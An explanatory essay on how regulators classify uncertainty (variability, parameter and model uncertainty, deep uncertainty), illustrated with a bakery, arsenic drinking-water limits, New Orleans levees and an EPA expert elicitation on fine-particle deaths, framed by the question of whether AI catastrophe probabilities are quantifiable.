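# Variability, model and parameter uncertainty, and deep uncertainty, and where estimates of AI catastrophe belong

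## The three kinds of uncertainty and how they were defined

Uncertainty analysis studies how far an estimate may be wrong, why, and whether the error would matter to a decision. Government agencies rely on it when they regulate pollutants, because the evidence for limiting a chemical is seldom complete. Toxicologists may know what a substance does to laboratory animals but have little idea whether people react the same way. Inspectors may find a contaminant in the soil without knowing whether residents take any of it in. Analysts sort these gaps by the kind of work they require. A survey will close some, better theory might close others, and a few will remain when the decision is due, no matter what anyone does.

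AI researchers and forecasters have published widely differing probabilities of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss caused by AI. One can treat these figures as rough estimates of an uncertain quantity, much like the estimated cancer risk from a contaminant, or doubt that anybody can yet put a number on the risk. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about what makes an uncertainty quantifiable, a question environmental regulators have worked on for decades. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) defines three kinds of uncertainty and matches each with methods.

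### The request from the Environmental Protection Agency

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for the study. The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, convened a committee of specialists in fields such as risk assessment, health economics, decision analysis and environmental law. The EPA wanted advice for its own decision makers and their state and local partners on how to manage risks of uncertain size and how to explain that uncertainty to the public.

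The agency had little choice but to address uncertainty. The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act require it to publish, as far as practicable, a central estimate of the risk, upper and lower bounds, and each significant uncertainty, along with the studies that would help resolve it. The agency also could not simply wait for better science. The Institute of Medicine reports that concerns about uncertainty had delayed rules, including those on dioxin, while some uncertainty analyses had produced nothing officials needed for the decision at hand. More statistical tools were also becoming available, and someone had to decide when each was worth using.

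The EPA had asked how best to use "quantitative information" on uncertainty, which the committee took to include descriptions in words as well as numbers. A presidential and congressional commission had gone further in 1997, recommending words over numbers for routine assessments because it thought the public would understand them more easily. Studies from 1986 onwards have found, however, that different people interpret the same words differently. The committee considered uncertainty about the cost of a rule and the availability of the technology it would require, in addition to health risk. It feared that officials who refined only the health estimate would be falsely confident that they had dealt with the most important uncertainties.

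### The definitions, with a bakery as the example

Suppose a baker sells 120 loaves on an average day, with a standard deviation of 15 (roughly, the typical distance of a day's sales from the average). The Institute of Medicine would class these daily ups and downs as *variability and heterogeneity*, meaning real differences between people, places or times that more data can describe better but not remove. Many fields call this *aleatory uncertainty*. The baker can plan for this variation once she knows its distribution. If sales follow a bell curve, 139 loaves (the average plus 1.28 standard deviations) will be enough on about nine days in ten, though she can't predict from her records which days will need more.

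Heterogeneity is the part of the variation that an analyst can trace to differences between groups. If the shop opens six days a week and sells an average of 116 loaves on weekdays and 140 on Saturdays, the overall average is still 120. But once the baker treats Saturdays separately, the standard deviation within each group drops from 15 to about 12. The total variation is unchanged, but the baker now knows where some of it comes from. The committee describes dividing human populations in the same way, by age, income or region, which narrows the distribution within each group.

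*Parameter uncertainty* means not knowing the value of a quantity inside an accepted model. The baker's average of 120 is an estimate from, say, 36 days of trading. Its standard error, the usual measure of how far it may lie from the true average, is 15 divided by the square root of 36, or 2.5 loaves. After 900 days it would be 15 divided by 30, or half a loaf, while the day-to-day standard deviation would still be about 15. The practical reason for keeping the two numbers apart is that more data shrinks only the standard error.

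*Model uncertainty* is not knowing which model, which variables or which functional form is right. The baker's sales dip a little as the days get warmer. Her records cover only spring temperatures, and a straight line and a curve that steepens with heat fit them about equally well, but the two give very different forecasts for a heatwave in August. Regulators face the same problem whenever they extrapolate from the high doses in an experiment to the low doses in a water supply. The Institute of Medicine says that theory rarely helps to choose the form. It recommends checking how well each candidate fits the observed data and comparing what the candidates project, but acknowledges that this does not always work. It also counts uncertainty about whether findings carry over from one setting to another, such as from rats to people, as model uncertainty.

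Model and parameter uncertainty together make up *epistemic uncertainty*, which research can in principle reduce.

Now the landlord offers the baker a fifteen-year lease and wants an answer by Friday. Her trade depends on the offices across the road, and she has no idea whether they will still be there in ten years, or whether people will still buy bread from shops like hers. Her business partner has a different theory of what drives the neighbourhood. He would also accept a lower income in exchange for free evenings, and she would not. This is *deep uncertainty*. The committee describes it as uncertainty that further research is unlikely to reduce before the decision is due. The committee also draws on Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003). Their *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* counts uncertainty as deep if analysts lack, or decision makers disagree about, at least one of three things: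 a model of how the system works, probability distributions for its key variables and parameters, or a way to value the possible outcomes.

The committee treats the two accounts as one, but they are not equivalent. The timing test alone is too broad. The baker cannot shrink her standard error of 2.5 loaves before Friday, yet she and her partner both accept the figure and can calculate with it, so it would be odd to call that uncertainty deep. The account based on knowledge and agreement ignores time, so alone it would cover a dispute that a month of measurement could settle. It seems best to call uncertainty deep only when the parties lack an agreed model, set of probabilities or valuation, and research will not supply one in time.

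The committee expects deep uncertainty where scientists do not understand the underlying process or fundamentally disagree about it, and where nobody has a method for measuring it, as with the combined effect of several chemicals. Very long time horizons are another common source. One of the committee's examples is the movement of radioactive material out of an underground repository over the next 100,000 years.

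### Methods and goals for each kind

The committee then relates the three kinds of uncertainty to the legal situations in which the EPA works. Sometimes the law allows the agency to consider only health effects, as when it sets national air quality standards. For other rules, such as the enforceable limits on contaminants in drinking water, the agency must also consider what technology can achieve and at what cost. The table below summarizes the Institute of Medicine's scheme.

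| Kind of uncertainty | Only health effects count | Available technology counts | Costs and benefits count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability and heterogeneity | Safety or default factors if data are scarce; statistical distributions, including extreme values, if data exist | Statistics for direct assessments and for the analysis of technological choices | Statistics for cost-effectiveness, cost–benefit and multiattribute utility analysis |
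| Model and parameter uncertainty | Expert judgment with safety or default factors if data are scarce; expert elicitation and probability distributions if data exist | Formal expert elicitation on availability; expert judgment on technological choices | Expert judgment for cost-effectiveness, cost–benefit and decision analysis |
| Deep uncertainty | Scenario analysis and robust decision making | The same | The same |

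Analysts study variability to find out which groups a hazard affects differently, how large the differences are, and how much people vary within each group. Their basic tool is statistics. When they have plenty of data, they fit a probability distribution and often focus on its far end, because a regulator may care more about the most exposed or most sensitive people than about the average person. Without such data, they use a safety factor, a fixed margin built into the permitted level. In 1996, for example, Congress told the EPA to apply an additional tenfold margin for infants and children when setting limits for pesticide residues with threshold effects.

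For model and parameter uncertainty, the committee turns to expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining quantitative judgments from specialists. They might be asked, for instance, for a probability distribution for the slope of a dose–response curve, which relates the amount of a substance to the harm it does. The committee does not regard elicitation as a substitute for research and wants the experts to work from the best data and models available. To compare the possibilities, analysts run the assessment with different functional forms, or with a range of values for an uncertain parameter, and see how much the answer changes. If the baker's two curves both imply that she should bake less in August, she need not choose between them. If one curve gives 110 loaves and the other gives 60, she should spend her time on that choice.

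Deep uncertainty has the same entry in every column: scenario analysis and robust decision making. Scenario analysis means working out what each option would do in several possible futures, usually without assigning them probabilities. Robust decision making means looking for options that do acceptably well across many plausible futures, including bad ones, rather than the option that does best in the most likely future. The Institute of Medicine calls the goal in this row "fundamentally different". Analysts no longer try to estimate the size of a risk. They describe how things could go badly, ask whether a proposed measure would prevent that, and set a time to review the decision. For the baker, this might mean holding out for a clause that lets her leave after five years. The clause would help her in most futures where the street declines, and she can see that without knowing how likely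 any of them is.

The kind of uncertainty determines the method fairly closely in the health column, but less closely in the cost–benefit column. The committee says that cost–benefit analysis runs in the same way whether the uncertainty comes from variability or from models and parameters. The first two rows differ mostly in where the numbers come from, which is data in the first and experts in the second. The third row differs more sharply, because without an agreed set of probabilities, nobody can compute the expectation needed for a rule such as "choose the option with the highest expected net benefit".

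Even that division is not absolute, because the Institute of Medicine's summary also recommends value-of-information methods for deep uncertainty. These methods estimate the expected gain from learning something before choosing rather than after, which normally requires probabilities. An analyst could calculate that gain under several rival sets of probabilities and see whether the research looks worthwhile under all of them, but this would adapt the method.

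### Two kinds by nature and one by level

In Chapter 1, the Institute of Medicine committee defines two categories by the source of uncertainty: variability and heterogeneity, and model and parameter uncertainty. It then adds deep uncertainty as a third category, based on the *level* of uncertainty, and writes that uncertainty from either of the first two sources can be deep. A note to the table of methods repeats this point. The summary simply lists the three categories, so someone who read only the summary would think each uncertainty belongs in just one of them.

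The first two kinds of uncertainty are defined by their source. Variability comes from real differences in the world, while model and parameter uncertainty comes from gaps in what people know. Deep uncertainty is defined by its degree, meaning that the people concerned cannot, in the time they have, describe it with probabilities that they accept. The kinds can therefore overlap, because uncertainty from either source can also be deep.

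The lease is an example of model uncertainty that is also deep. Deep variability is less obvious, because variation sounds like something a known distribution can describe. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) gives a helpful example from an older textbook. The weights of all the babies born in Washington, D.C., in 2000 vary, and someone could compile their exact distribution from hospital records. The weights of the babies born there in 2020 vary too, but in 2003 nobody had seen that distribution. An analyst could still put one probability distribution on its average and another on its spread, which would be ordinary parameter uncertainty about a variable quantity. For babies born a few centuries later, even those distributions would be hard to defend. The weights would still vary, but the analyst would have little basis for saying by how much.

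The first two rows of the table therefore apply only to uncertainty that is not deep, so an analyst who has correctly labelled something as variability still has to establish whether the uncertainty is deep before choosing a row. If it is deep, the remedy is scenarios and robust options, whatever the source. If it is not, the choice between statistics and expert judgment depends on the source.

Whether uncertainty is deep also depends on the deadline and on who has a say in the decision, whereas its nature does not. The number of loaves sold varies from day to day whatever the baker has to decide. But if she had two years to answer the landlord, she could research some of what she doesn't know, and if her partner left the business, the dispute over free evenings would end. The same uncertainty can therefore be deep for a decision due this week and manageable for one due in ten years.

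Most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe looks epistemic. It concerns how future systems will behave and which account of their development is right. People could agree on this and still disagree about whether the uncertainty is deep, and therefore whether experts' probabilities are the right tool.

### Older and rival schemes

The committee departed from earlier Academies reports by counting variability as a kind of uncertainty. The 1983 report on risk assessment in the federal government, known as the Red Book, called "pervasive uncertainty" the dominant analytic difficulty but did not treat variability as a type of uncertainty. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) says that the need to confront uncertainty had changed little since then, and gives variability a separate chapter. Kimberly Thompson, in *Variability and Uncertainty Meet Risk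 Management and Risk Communication*, connects that report's advice with the growing popularity of probabilistic methods, including tools developed with EPA support that show a whole distribution of risk. The Academies' *Science and Decisions* (2009) still separated the two, defining uncertainty as missing or incomplete information and variability as true differences in attributes.

The older usage has some merit. A regulator who learns that a contaminant badly harms one person in a hundred and leaves the rest alone can consider how to protect that person. A regulator who thinks there is a one per cent chance that the contaminant harms everybody is in a different position, even though the expected number of people harmed is the same. Walker and colleagues call the failure to separate these two cases a common mistake and illustrate it with a coin. Someone tossing a fair coin knows that it lands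 heads half the time but cannot predict the next toss. If the coin may be bent, they don't know the long-run frequency either.

The 2013 committee did not dispute any of this. It broadened the term because a decision maker has to cope with missing information, differences between people, and uncertainty about the size of those differences all at once. Climate researchers, among others, already used "uncertainty" in this wider sense. Using one word for both variability and missing information matters little as long as the calculation keeps them separate.

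The economist Frank Knight had drawn another distinction in 1921, between risk, which people can calculate, and uncertainty, which they cannot. His distinction depends on whether usable probabilities are available, so what he called uncertainty is close to deep uncertainty, and both of his categories can include variability and ignorance.

The phrase "deep uncertainty" is much newer. Lempert and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation RAND, took it from a 2001 talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about the position of climate policymakers, and wrote the definition themselves. They were writing about policies whose effects lie decades away, where surprises are inevitable and, they warned, a plan optimised for one best guess may fail. Their definition includes disagreement about how to value outcomes, which fits awkwardly into the committee's scheme. The baker and her partner, for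 example, could agree on every fact about the street and still be unable to decide because they value the outcomes differently. Such disagreement is neither variation in the world nor ignorance about a model, so if it can make an uncertainty deep, some deep uncertainty belongs to neither of the committee's two natures.

RAND has since changed the wording slightly. In the 2003 text, the condition was that analysts do not know or the parties to a decision cannot agree. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* instead refers to "experts or stakeholders" who do not know or cannot agree. The change matters when specialists are divided. A standing disagreement among experts about the right model is enough to meet the newer definition, but the older one also requires showing that the disagreement leaves the analysts without an answer or divides the people who have to decide.

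Walker and colleagues offer the main alternative to simply dividing uncertainty into deep and not deep. They describe every uncertainty by its location in the analysis (the framing of the problem, the model, the inputs or the parameters), its nature, and its level. The lowest level is determinism, an ideal in which people know everything precisely. Next is statistical uncertainty, which probabilities describe adequately. In scenario uncertainty, analysts can list possible outcomes but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to say how likely each one is. In recognised ignorance, even the basis for writing scenarios is weak, and in total ignorance, people do not know what they do not know. Variability can fall at any level from statistical uncertainty onwards, which the Institute of Medicine's summary leaves out.

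They are also more cautious about claiming that research reduces epistemic uncertainty, because new findings sometimes show that a process is more complicated than anyone had thought, which widens the range of plausible answers. They also accept that the line between epistemic uncertainty and chance is often a matter of convenience and judgment. What counts as irreducible chance in one study may be a missing variable in the next, just as some of the baker's good days seemed unpredictable until they turned out to be Saturdays.

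*Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, expands the scale to five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At the first, people admit to some doubt but do not measure it. At the second, they can give probabilities. At the third, they can rank the possible futures by likelihood but cannot attach numbers. At the fourth, they can list possible futures but cannot rank them or cannot agree on a ranking. The entry brings in the 2003 definition of deep uncertainty at this level. At the fifth, they know only that they do not know.

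The third level has no counterpart in the Institute of Medicine's scheme, and it seems a useful addition. The baker may well think the offices are more likely to stay than go, but have no grounds for choosing between 60 and 90 per cent. Similarly, someone may think one route to AI catastrophe is more likely than another but be unwilling to put a percentage on either. The finer scale requires analysts to judge the level and the nature of uncertainty separately for each part of a model. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that this can take considerable work, and in 2003 they had not yet tried the full scheme on real cases. The Institute of Medicine's coarser division comes with methods, but its committee gave no operational test for deciding when an uncertainty is deep.

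## Arsenic in drinking water and the differences between people

Arsenic enters drinking water from natural deposits, farming and industry, and it causes cancers of the skin, bladder and lung. People's intake depends on how much arsenic is in their local water and how much of that water they drink, and people with the same intake do not all react the same way. A regulator setting one national limit therefore has to deal with differences between people as well as gaps in the science.

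From 1942, the US limit for arsenic in drinking water was 50 parts per billion (50 micrograms per litre). In 1999 a National Research Council subcommittee concluded that this limit did not protect public health. It thought the lifetime risk of all cancers at that level could be on the order of 1 in 100, although according to the National Academies, two of its 16 members did not accept the figure without further work on lung cancer. The EPA proposed a limit of 5 parts per billion and settled on 10 in January 2001. Then, under a new administration, it delayed the rule and asked for another review.

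### The risk figures and the limit

The National Research Council published the review as *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001). Its subcommittee estimated the risk at four concentrations but was not asked to weigh costs or recommend a limit. The table gives its estimates of extra cancer cases per 10,000 people who drink the water all their lives.

| Cancer | 3 parts per billion | 5 parts per billion | 10 parts per billion | 20 parts per billion |
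|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder, women | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Lung, women | 5 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Bladder, men | 7 | 11 | 23 | 45 |
| Lung, men | 4 | 7 | 14 | 27 |

For the two cancers combined, the estimated risk is about 10 cases per 10,000 people at 3 parts per billion, and 30 per 10,000 women and 37 per 10,000 men at 10 parts per billion. These are central estimates rather than worst cases. They are based on data from southwestern Taiwan, where people had drunk water with much more arsenic. The subcommittee extended the results down to American levels with a straight line, a choice it described as partly one of policy. It also adjusted for dose, assuming that a typical Taiwanese villager weighed 50 kg and drank just over 2 litres a day, while a typical American weighed 70 kg and drank 1 litre. On these assumptions, the same water gave the villager about three times as much arsenic per kilogram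 of body weight.

In October 2001 the EPA confirmed the limit of 10. According to the Institute of Medicine, scientists estimated the risk at each level, and the regulator considered costs in deciding how much risk to accept. The Institute adds that the further uncertainty analysis did not change the decision. But the new risk estimates were higher than those used for the January rule, and a regulator who gave less weight to cost could have used them to defend a limit of 5.

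The figures are also less precise than they look. The 95 per cent confidence limits lie within 12 per cent of each estimate, but the National Research Council warned that these limits reflect only statistical variation in a large data set. Its subcommittee multiplied the relative risks from Taiwan by American background rates of cancer. With Taiwanese background rates, the totals at 10 parts per billion fall from 30 and 37 to 14 and 13, and the members could not agree whether the American rates were the better choice.

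EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Inorganic Arsenic* (2025) pooled the results of many studies and estimated 7.9 extra bladder cancers and 10.1 extra lung cancers per 10,000 people at 10 parts per billion. The total of 18 is roughly half the 2001 figure. The risk factor in an older EPA summary, *Arsenic, Inorganic*, had implied about 5 per 10,000.

The larger change concerned other diseases. At the same concentration, the EPA now estimates 110 extra cases of ischaemic heart disease (caused by poor blood supply to the heart) and 129 of diabetes, together about thirteen times the number of cancers. In 2001 the subcommittee had seen evidence linking arsenic to diabetes and high blood pressure, but could not quantify the risk at low doses and asked officials to consider it qualitatively. The 12 per cent margin therefore did not cover most of the harm the agency now expects.

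### Distributions, groups and the most exposed person

For the 2001 rule, the EPA used a distribution of water intake that accounted for age, sex and weight, and ran a Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer draws a random value from the distribution of each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a spread of doses or risks across the population instead of one figure for an average person.

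Analysts can also split the population into groups. Formula-fed babies drink far more water for their weight than adults do, and the EPA planned to issue separate advice that they be given low-arsenic water. A study that fails to separate groups can reach the wrong conclusion. A Utah study found no link between arsenic and internal cancers, but it compared a population whose religion forbids smoking with all the people of Utah, many of whom have no such rule. Smoking causes both lung and bladder cancer, so the comparison could have hidden an effect of arsenic. The National Research Council left the study out of its calculations, partly for this reason.

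Neither method accounts for every difference between people. People vary markedly in how their bodies process arsenic, and this probably affects their susceptibility, but the subcommittee did not know how to include it in the calculation. It knew that the variability existed but not how large it was, which is parameter uncertainty about variability.

A third approach is to base the decision on the person with the highest exposure. Analysts estimate that person's lifetime cancer risk under each possible rule, say 1 in 10,000 under one and 1 in a million under another, and the official chooses the risk to allow. The Institute of Medicine likes this because it makes the official's value judgment explicit. This approach works only if the analysts can say how much that person differs from a typical member of the population and how sure they are of the difference.

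### Separating the two in a calculation

Suppose the median resident of a town takes in 10 micrograms of arsenic a day from water, and intake follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the intakes form a bell curve. The geometric standard deviation is 3, so about two-thirds of residents take in between a third and three times the median. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the resident at the 95th percentile takes in 3 to the power 1.645, or about 6.1, times the median, which is about 61 micrograms a day.

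All of that is variability. Suppose also that nobody has measured the median well, and it could be anywhere from half to twice the central estimate, or 5 to 20 micrograms. The resident at the 95th percentile still gets about six times the median, but that amount could be anywhere from 30 to 120 micrograms, or 3 to 12 times the central estimate of the median.

A random survey of about ten residents would leave the median uncertain by roughly a factor of 2, if the spread is already known. A survey of 1,000 would reduce that margin to about 7 per cent and narrow the range for the highly exposed resident to between 57 and 65 micrograms. She would still be taking in six times as much as her median neighbour. To change that, the town would have to treat the worst wells or supply her with other water.

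Analysts use a two-stage Monte Carlo analysis, which *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of the National Academies' *Science and Decisions*, describes as a way to separate variability and uncertainty as far as possible. The computer draws a possible median, simulates thousands of residents around it, and then repeats the process with another median. Each round produces one possible distribution of intake across the town. In the example, about 2 per cent of residents would take in more than 100 micrograms a day with the central median, compared with 0.3 per cent with the lowest and 7 per cent with the highest.

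If the analysts combined variability and uncertainty in a single distribution instead, its 95th percentile would be about 67 micrograms. An official could not tell from that number whether to pay for a survey or for water filters.

### Safety factors and how they stack

For many chemicals, analysts have no distribution to fit. The EPA takes a dose that caused no harm in animals and by default divides it by 10, in case people are more sensitive than the animals. It usually divides by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. These defaults let the agency act without waiting for research and treat chemicals consistently. But the Institute of Medicine says their accuracy is largely unknown, so nobody can say how much protection a given factor provides.

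Data on how people differ can replace the default factor of 10. In 2000 an Academies committee looked at how differently people's bodies handle methylmercury, a pollutant found in fish, and recommended a factor of 2 to 3 instead. In its 2025 arsenic assessment the EPA started from a cautious estimate of the dose that measurably raises the risk of diabetes, 0.174 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, and divided it by 3. The result is 0.058, and the same calculation for heart disease gives 0.057. The agency rounded both to a *reference dose* of 0.06, a daily intake that it considers likely to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime. A factor of 10 would have given about 0.017.

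Under the 2001 assumption that a 70 kg American drinks 1 litre a day, water at the legal limit supplies 0.14 micrograms of arsenic per kilogram of body weight a day, more than twice the reference dose. This comparison does not show how much harm follows, because a reference dose does not indicate how fast risk rises above it. The estimates of 110 and 129 extra cases do show this harm, which is why the EPA publishes both kinds of figure and recommends estimates of extra cases for cost–benefit work.

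Multiplying several safety factors can make an estimate more cautious than intended. Suppose a person's effective dose depends on the arsenic in their well, how much they drink and how their body processes it, and that each varies independently with a geometric standard deviation of 3. A cautious analyst takes the 95th percentile of each, about 6.1 times its median, and multiplies the three to get about 225 times the median dose. But few people are that high on all three. The standard deviation of the dose's logarithm is only the square root of 3 times that of each factor's logarithm, so the true 95th percentile is about 23 times the median. Only about one person in 450 exceeds the analyst's figure, when the aim was one in 20.

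The size of the overshoot depends on whether arsenic levels, water intake and the body's handling of arsenic vary independently. If the people with the worst wells also drink the most and process arsenic worst, 225 could be about right. This may help explain why Alison Cullen found in 1994 that cautious assumptions compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others. The Institute of Medicine says it is unclear how often serious overshooting occurs, but objects that the resulting rules can cost far more than the benefits justify, even though no official chose that level of caution.

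There is also evidence that the usual factors can be too small. The National Academies list an estimate that smokers are 20 times as sensitive as non-smokers to lung cancer from arsenic, more than a factor of 10 would cover. They also point out that, apart from an allowance for early life, the EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines assume people are equally susceptible to a chemical unless there is evidence otherwise for that chemical. *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, a law journal article, argues that critics who think official estimates are too cautious pay too little attention to uncertainty and to differences between people. An assessment can be too cautious about water intake and not cautious enough about susceptibility, and the errors need not cancel out.

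### The New Orleans levees and the limits of a fitted tail

A fitted distribution is least reliable in its tail, where there are few observations. Some distributions have *fat tails*, meaning that probability falls only slowly as values become more extreme. A result more than four standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 30,000 trials with a bell curve, but about once in 300 with a common fat-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) that has the same standard deviation. The two can look much alike near the middle. Extreme-value statistics addresses this by modelling the extremes themselves, such as the highest flood of each year, instead of extrapolating from a curve fitted to all the data.

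The Institute of Medicine illustrates the danger with New Orleans. When the US Army Corps of Engineers was building levees and floodwalls there in the 1970s and 1980s, it estimated that a Category 4 hurricane, the second-highest class, would occur once in 100 years. Yet Hurricane Betsy had nearly reached Category 5 at sea in 1965 before coming ashore southeast of the city as a Category 3, and Camille had struck neighbouring Mississippi as a Category 5 in 1969. Katrina devastated New Orleans in 2005, and Gustav followed three years later.

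These storms cast doubt on the estimate but do not refute it. Betsy had weakened by landfall, and Camille missed the city. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one Category 4 storm in any 20 years was still 18 per cent. Even a much longer record would not settle whether the estimate is right. The probability of exactly one such storm in a century is 37 per cent if the true rate is one in 100 years, and 27 per cent if it is one in 50.

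The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same. The extreme-value methods that statisticians have proposed for such cases correct a badly fitted tail, but they also assume that the underlying distribution is stable. In New Orleans, natural and man-made changes had reduced the protection the levees gave, and the models did not account for this. The reduced protection made a flood more likely without changing the chance of a hurricane, so the city could have become less safe even if the Corps was right about the storms.

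A better method and a longer record will help if the tail was badly fitted, but if the system has changed, the old record describes conditions that no longer exist, and adding more of it may make the estimate worse. The committee concedes that it may be impossible in practice to tell which error has occurred, since a run of severe storms could mean that the rate was always higher than anyone thought or that it has recently risen. Surveyors can check whether a levee has sunk without waiting for the next storm. To judge whether the storm rate has changed, analysts would need a physical account of what makes hurricanes more or less frequent, and they would have to decide which account to trust.

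## Deaths from fine particles and asking experts for an uncertain number

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are airborne specks less than 2.5 micrometres across that come from engines, power plants and other sources. As with arsenic, people differ in how much they take in and how well they tolerate them. But to weigh the costs and benefits of a national clean-air rule, the EPA mostly needs to know how much the adult death rate falls when the air gets slightly cleaner. This is a single number with a true value that nobody knows, so the uncertainty is mainly parameter uncertainty.

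Much of the case for clean-air rules depends on the deaths they are expected to avoid. According to the EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006), avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 per cent of the dollar benefits in the agency's reviews of the Clean Air Act and its analyses of diesel rules. *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact*, a journal article on the same research, puts the share at up to 90 per cent for proposed air rules. In 2002 a National Research Council committee advised the EPA to put probability distributions on its main uncertain quantities, and to ask experts for them where data were scarce or conflicting. The agency hired a consultancy, Industrial Economics, which ran a pilot with five experts in 2003 and 2004 and then a full study with 12.

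### Choosing and questioning the experts

To avoid picking the panel themselves, the consultants ranked researchers by their publications on air pollution and health and asked the top 32 to nominate ten people each. They split these nominators into four groups with different instructions. One group, for example, was asked for people who knew the long-term studies best, and another for people who had contributed most on biological mechanisms. Twenty-five replied. The top two nominees from each group, plus the most popular of the rest, made a panel of nine. Most were epidemiologists, so the EPA got another list from the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation, and the consultants approached people on it in random order until three agreed. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one expert in medicine.

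This procedure limited the sponsor's influence, but eight of the 12 experts selected had been on the list of nominators, although nobody could nominate themselves. Douglas Dockery and Arden Pope, lead authors on the two studies that the EPA often used to estimate these deaths, were both on the panel. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who understand the evidence best have usually produced some of it.

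Each expert received a binder of background material and more than 150 papers, and most attended a workshop in January 2006. Each then had a private interview of about eight hours. The main question was by what percentage annual deaths from all causes among US adults would change if average PM2.5 across the country fell permanently by 1 microgram per cubic metre.

The interviewers spent about half the time on the evidence before they asked for this number. They went through possible biological mechanisms, errors in measuring exposure, and other factors that might explain the link between dirty air and deaths. They also asked each expert to consider studies with contrary findings. The expert then chose the shape of the curve relating particles to deaths and gave five percentiles for its slope. His 5th percentile was the value he thought the true slope had a 5 per cent chance of falling below.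 The interviewers tried to start with the extremes, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Software showed him how many deaths his answer implied, next to the figures for smoking and other major risks.

Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, says that there are no satisfactory short cuts for complex scientific questions like those about climate change. It typically takes several months to develop and test the questions, and each interview is likely to take several hours. Part of the work is making the question precise. "The price of gas in 2010" sounds clear enough until someone asks which grade, in which place, at what time of year, and whether wholesale or retail. (Morgan was later one of six reviewers of the EPA study, as Mansfield and Patil (2006), in *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*, record.)

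Morgan also shows why experts should answer in numbers. In 1997 he asked members of the executive committee of the EPA's Science Advisory Board what probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "not likely" in a statement about whether a chemical causes cancer. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude, and some members' "likely" overlapped with other members' "not likely".

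### The answers

The table shows each expert's answer for a fall in PM2.5 from 12 to 11 micrograms per cubic metre, a change the consultants used in their test calculations. Four experts gave different answers for higher and lower pollution levels, and the table shows the ones that apply to this range. The fourth column gives each expert's best estimate of the probability that PM2.5 causes deaths at all.

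| Expert | Median fall in deaths (%) | 5th to 95th percentile (%) | Probability of a causal link | Range already includes doubt about causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.29 to 2.9 | 95% | Yes |
| B | 1.2 | 0.20 to 2.6 | 98% | No |
| C | 1.2 | 0.40 to 2.0 | 99% | Yes |
| D | 0.90 | 0.35 to 1.4 | 95% | No |
| E | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 99% | No |
| F | 1.1 | 0.77 to 1.6 | 100% | Yes |
| G | 1.0 | 0.70 to 1.3 | 70% | No |
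| H | 0.70 | 0 to 2.0 | 90% | Yes |
| I | 1.3 | 0.38 to 2.1 | 95% | No |
| J | 0.90 | 0.15 to 2.0 | 99% | Yes |
| K | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 35% | No |
| L | 1.0 | 0.20 to 1.6 | 99% | No |

About 2.4 million people died each year in the United States at the time, so one percentage point is roughly 24,000 deaths a year. The 12 medians range from 0.4 to 2.0 per cent, a factor of five, but ten lie between 0.7 and 1.6. The ranges of Experts E and K do not overlap, so at most one can contain the true value.

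Doubt about causality widens the gap between Experts K and E. K put the probability of a causal link at only 0.4, so he thought it more likely than not that cleaner air would save nobody. Simply multiplying that probability by his median estimate of a 0.35 per cent fall in deaths gives an expected fall of 0.14 per cent, or about 3,400 deaths a year. The same calculation for E gives about 47,500. If officials value each avoided death at $5 million, the benefit is about $17 billion a year on K's figures and $240 billion on E's. A rule that costs $10 billion a year is then worthwhile on both experts' figures, but one that costs $50 billion is worthwhile only on E's.

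Several experts disliked this multiplication. One said he could not fully set aside his doubts about causality when he gave a range that assumed it, so multiplying might count those doubts twice. Another said the two judgments might not be independent, in which case simple multiplication is wrong. The consultants showed the combined distributions at a workshop after the interviews but left them out of the final report.

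They published the 12 distributions separately instead of averaging them, partly because reviewers of the pilot had worried that an average might be a number none of the experts believed. As a check, they also pooled the distributions with equal weights. Leaving out Expert E lowered the mean by 8 per cent, leaving out Expert K raised it by 8 per cent, and leaving out any other expert moved it by less than 4 per cent. These changes were small because the experts' answers were close together. The choice of pooling rule matters much more for probabilities as widely spread as those for AI catastrophe.

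The EPA then used the elicitation results alongside published epidemiological studies. For example, when it compared possible limits for ozone, it also counted the benefits of the reduction in fine particles that the same measures would bring. It reported a range of values for those benefits, based on both sources, so readers could see how much the total depended on the choice of estimate.

The experts' ranges were almost always wider than the statistical margins in the most influential studies. This improves on the arsenic estimates, whose narrow limits reflected only statistical variation, because the experts could also allow for other weaknesses, such as using one monitor to represent the air across a whole city. Many of them thought this weakness had made the published effects too small, and adjusted their answers upwards.

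The answers had also risen since the pilot, in which the medians ranged from zero to 0.7 per cent and three of the five experts put the probability of a causal link at only 40 to 50 per cent. EPA attributes the rise mainly to new research, including a follow-up of one of the main studies and experiments on mice, but says the change of panel may have contributed. Ideally, elicited numbers change when the evidence does, but with panels of five and 12 it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the evidence and how much from the change of experts.

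### Why the question suited elicitation

The experts were estimating a well-defined quantity and had closely relevant data. All of them relied on a small set of studies that had followed large groups of people for years, chiefly a study of residents of six US cities and another run with the American Cancer Society. They could therefore argue about how far to adjust a published figure, which is easier than producing one from nothing.

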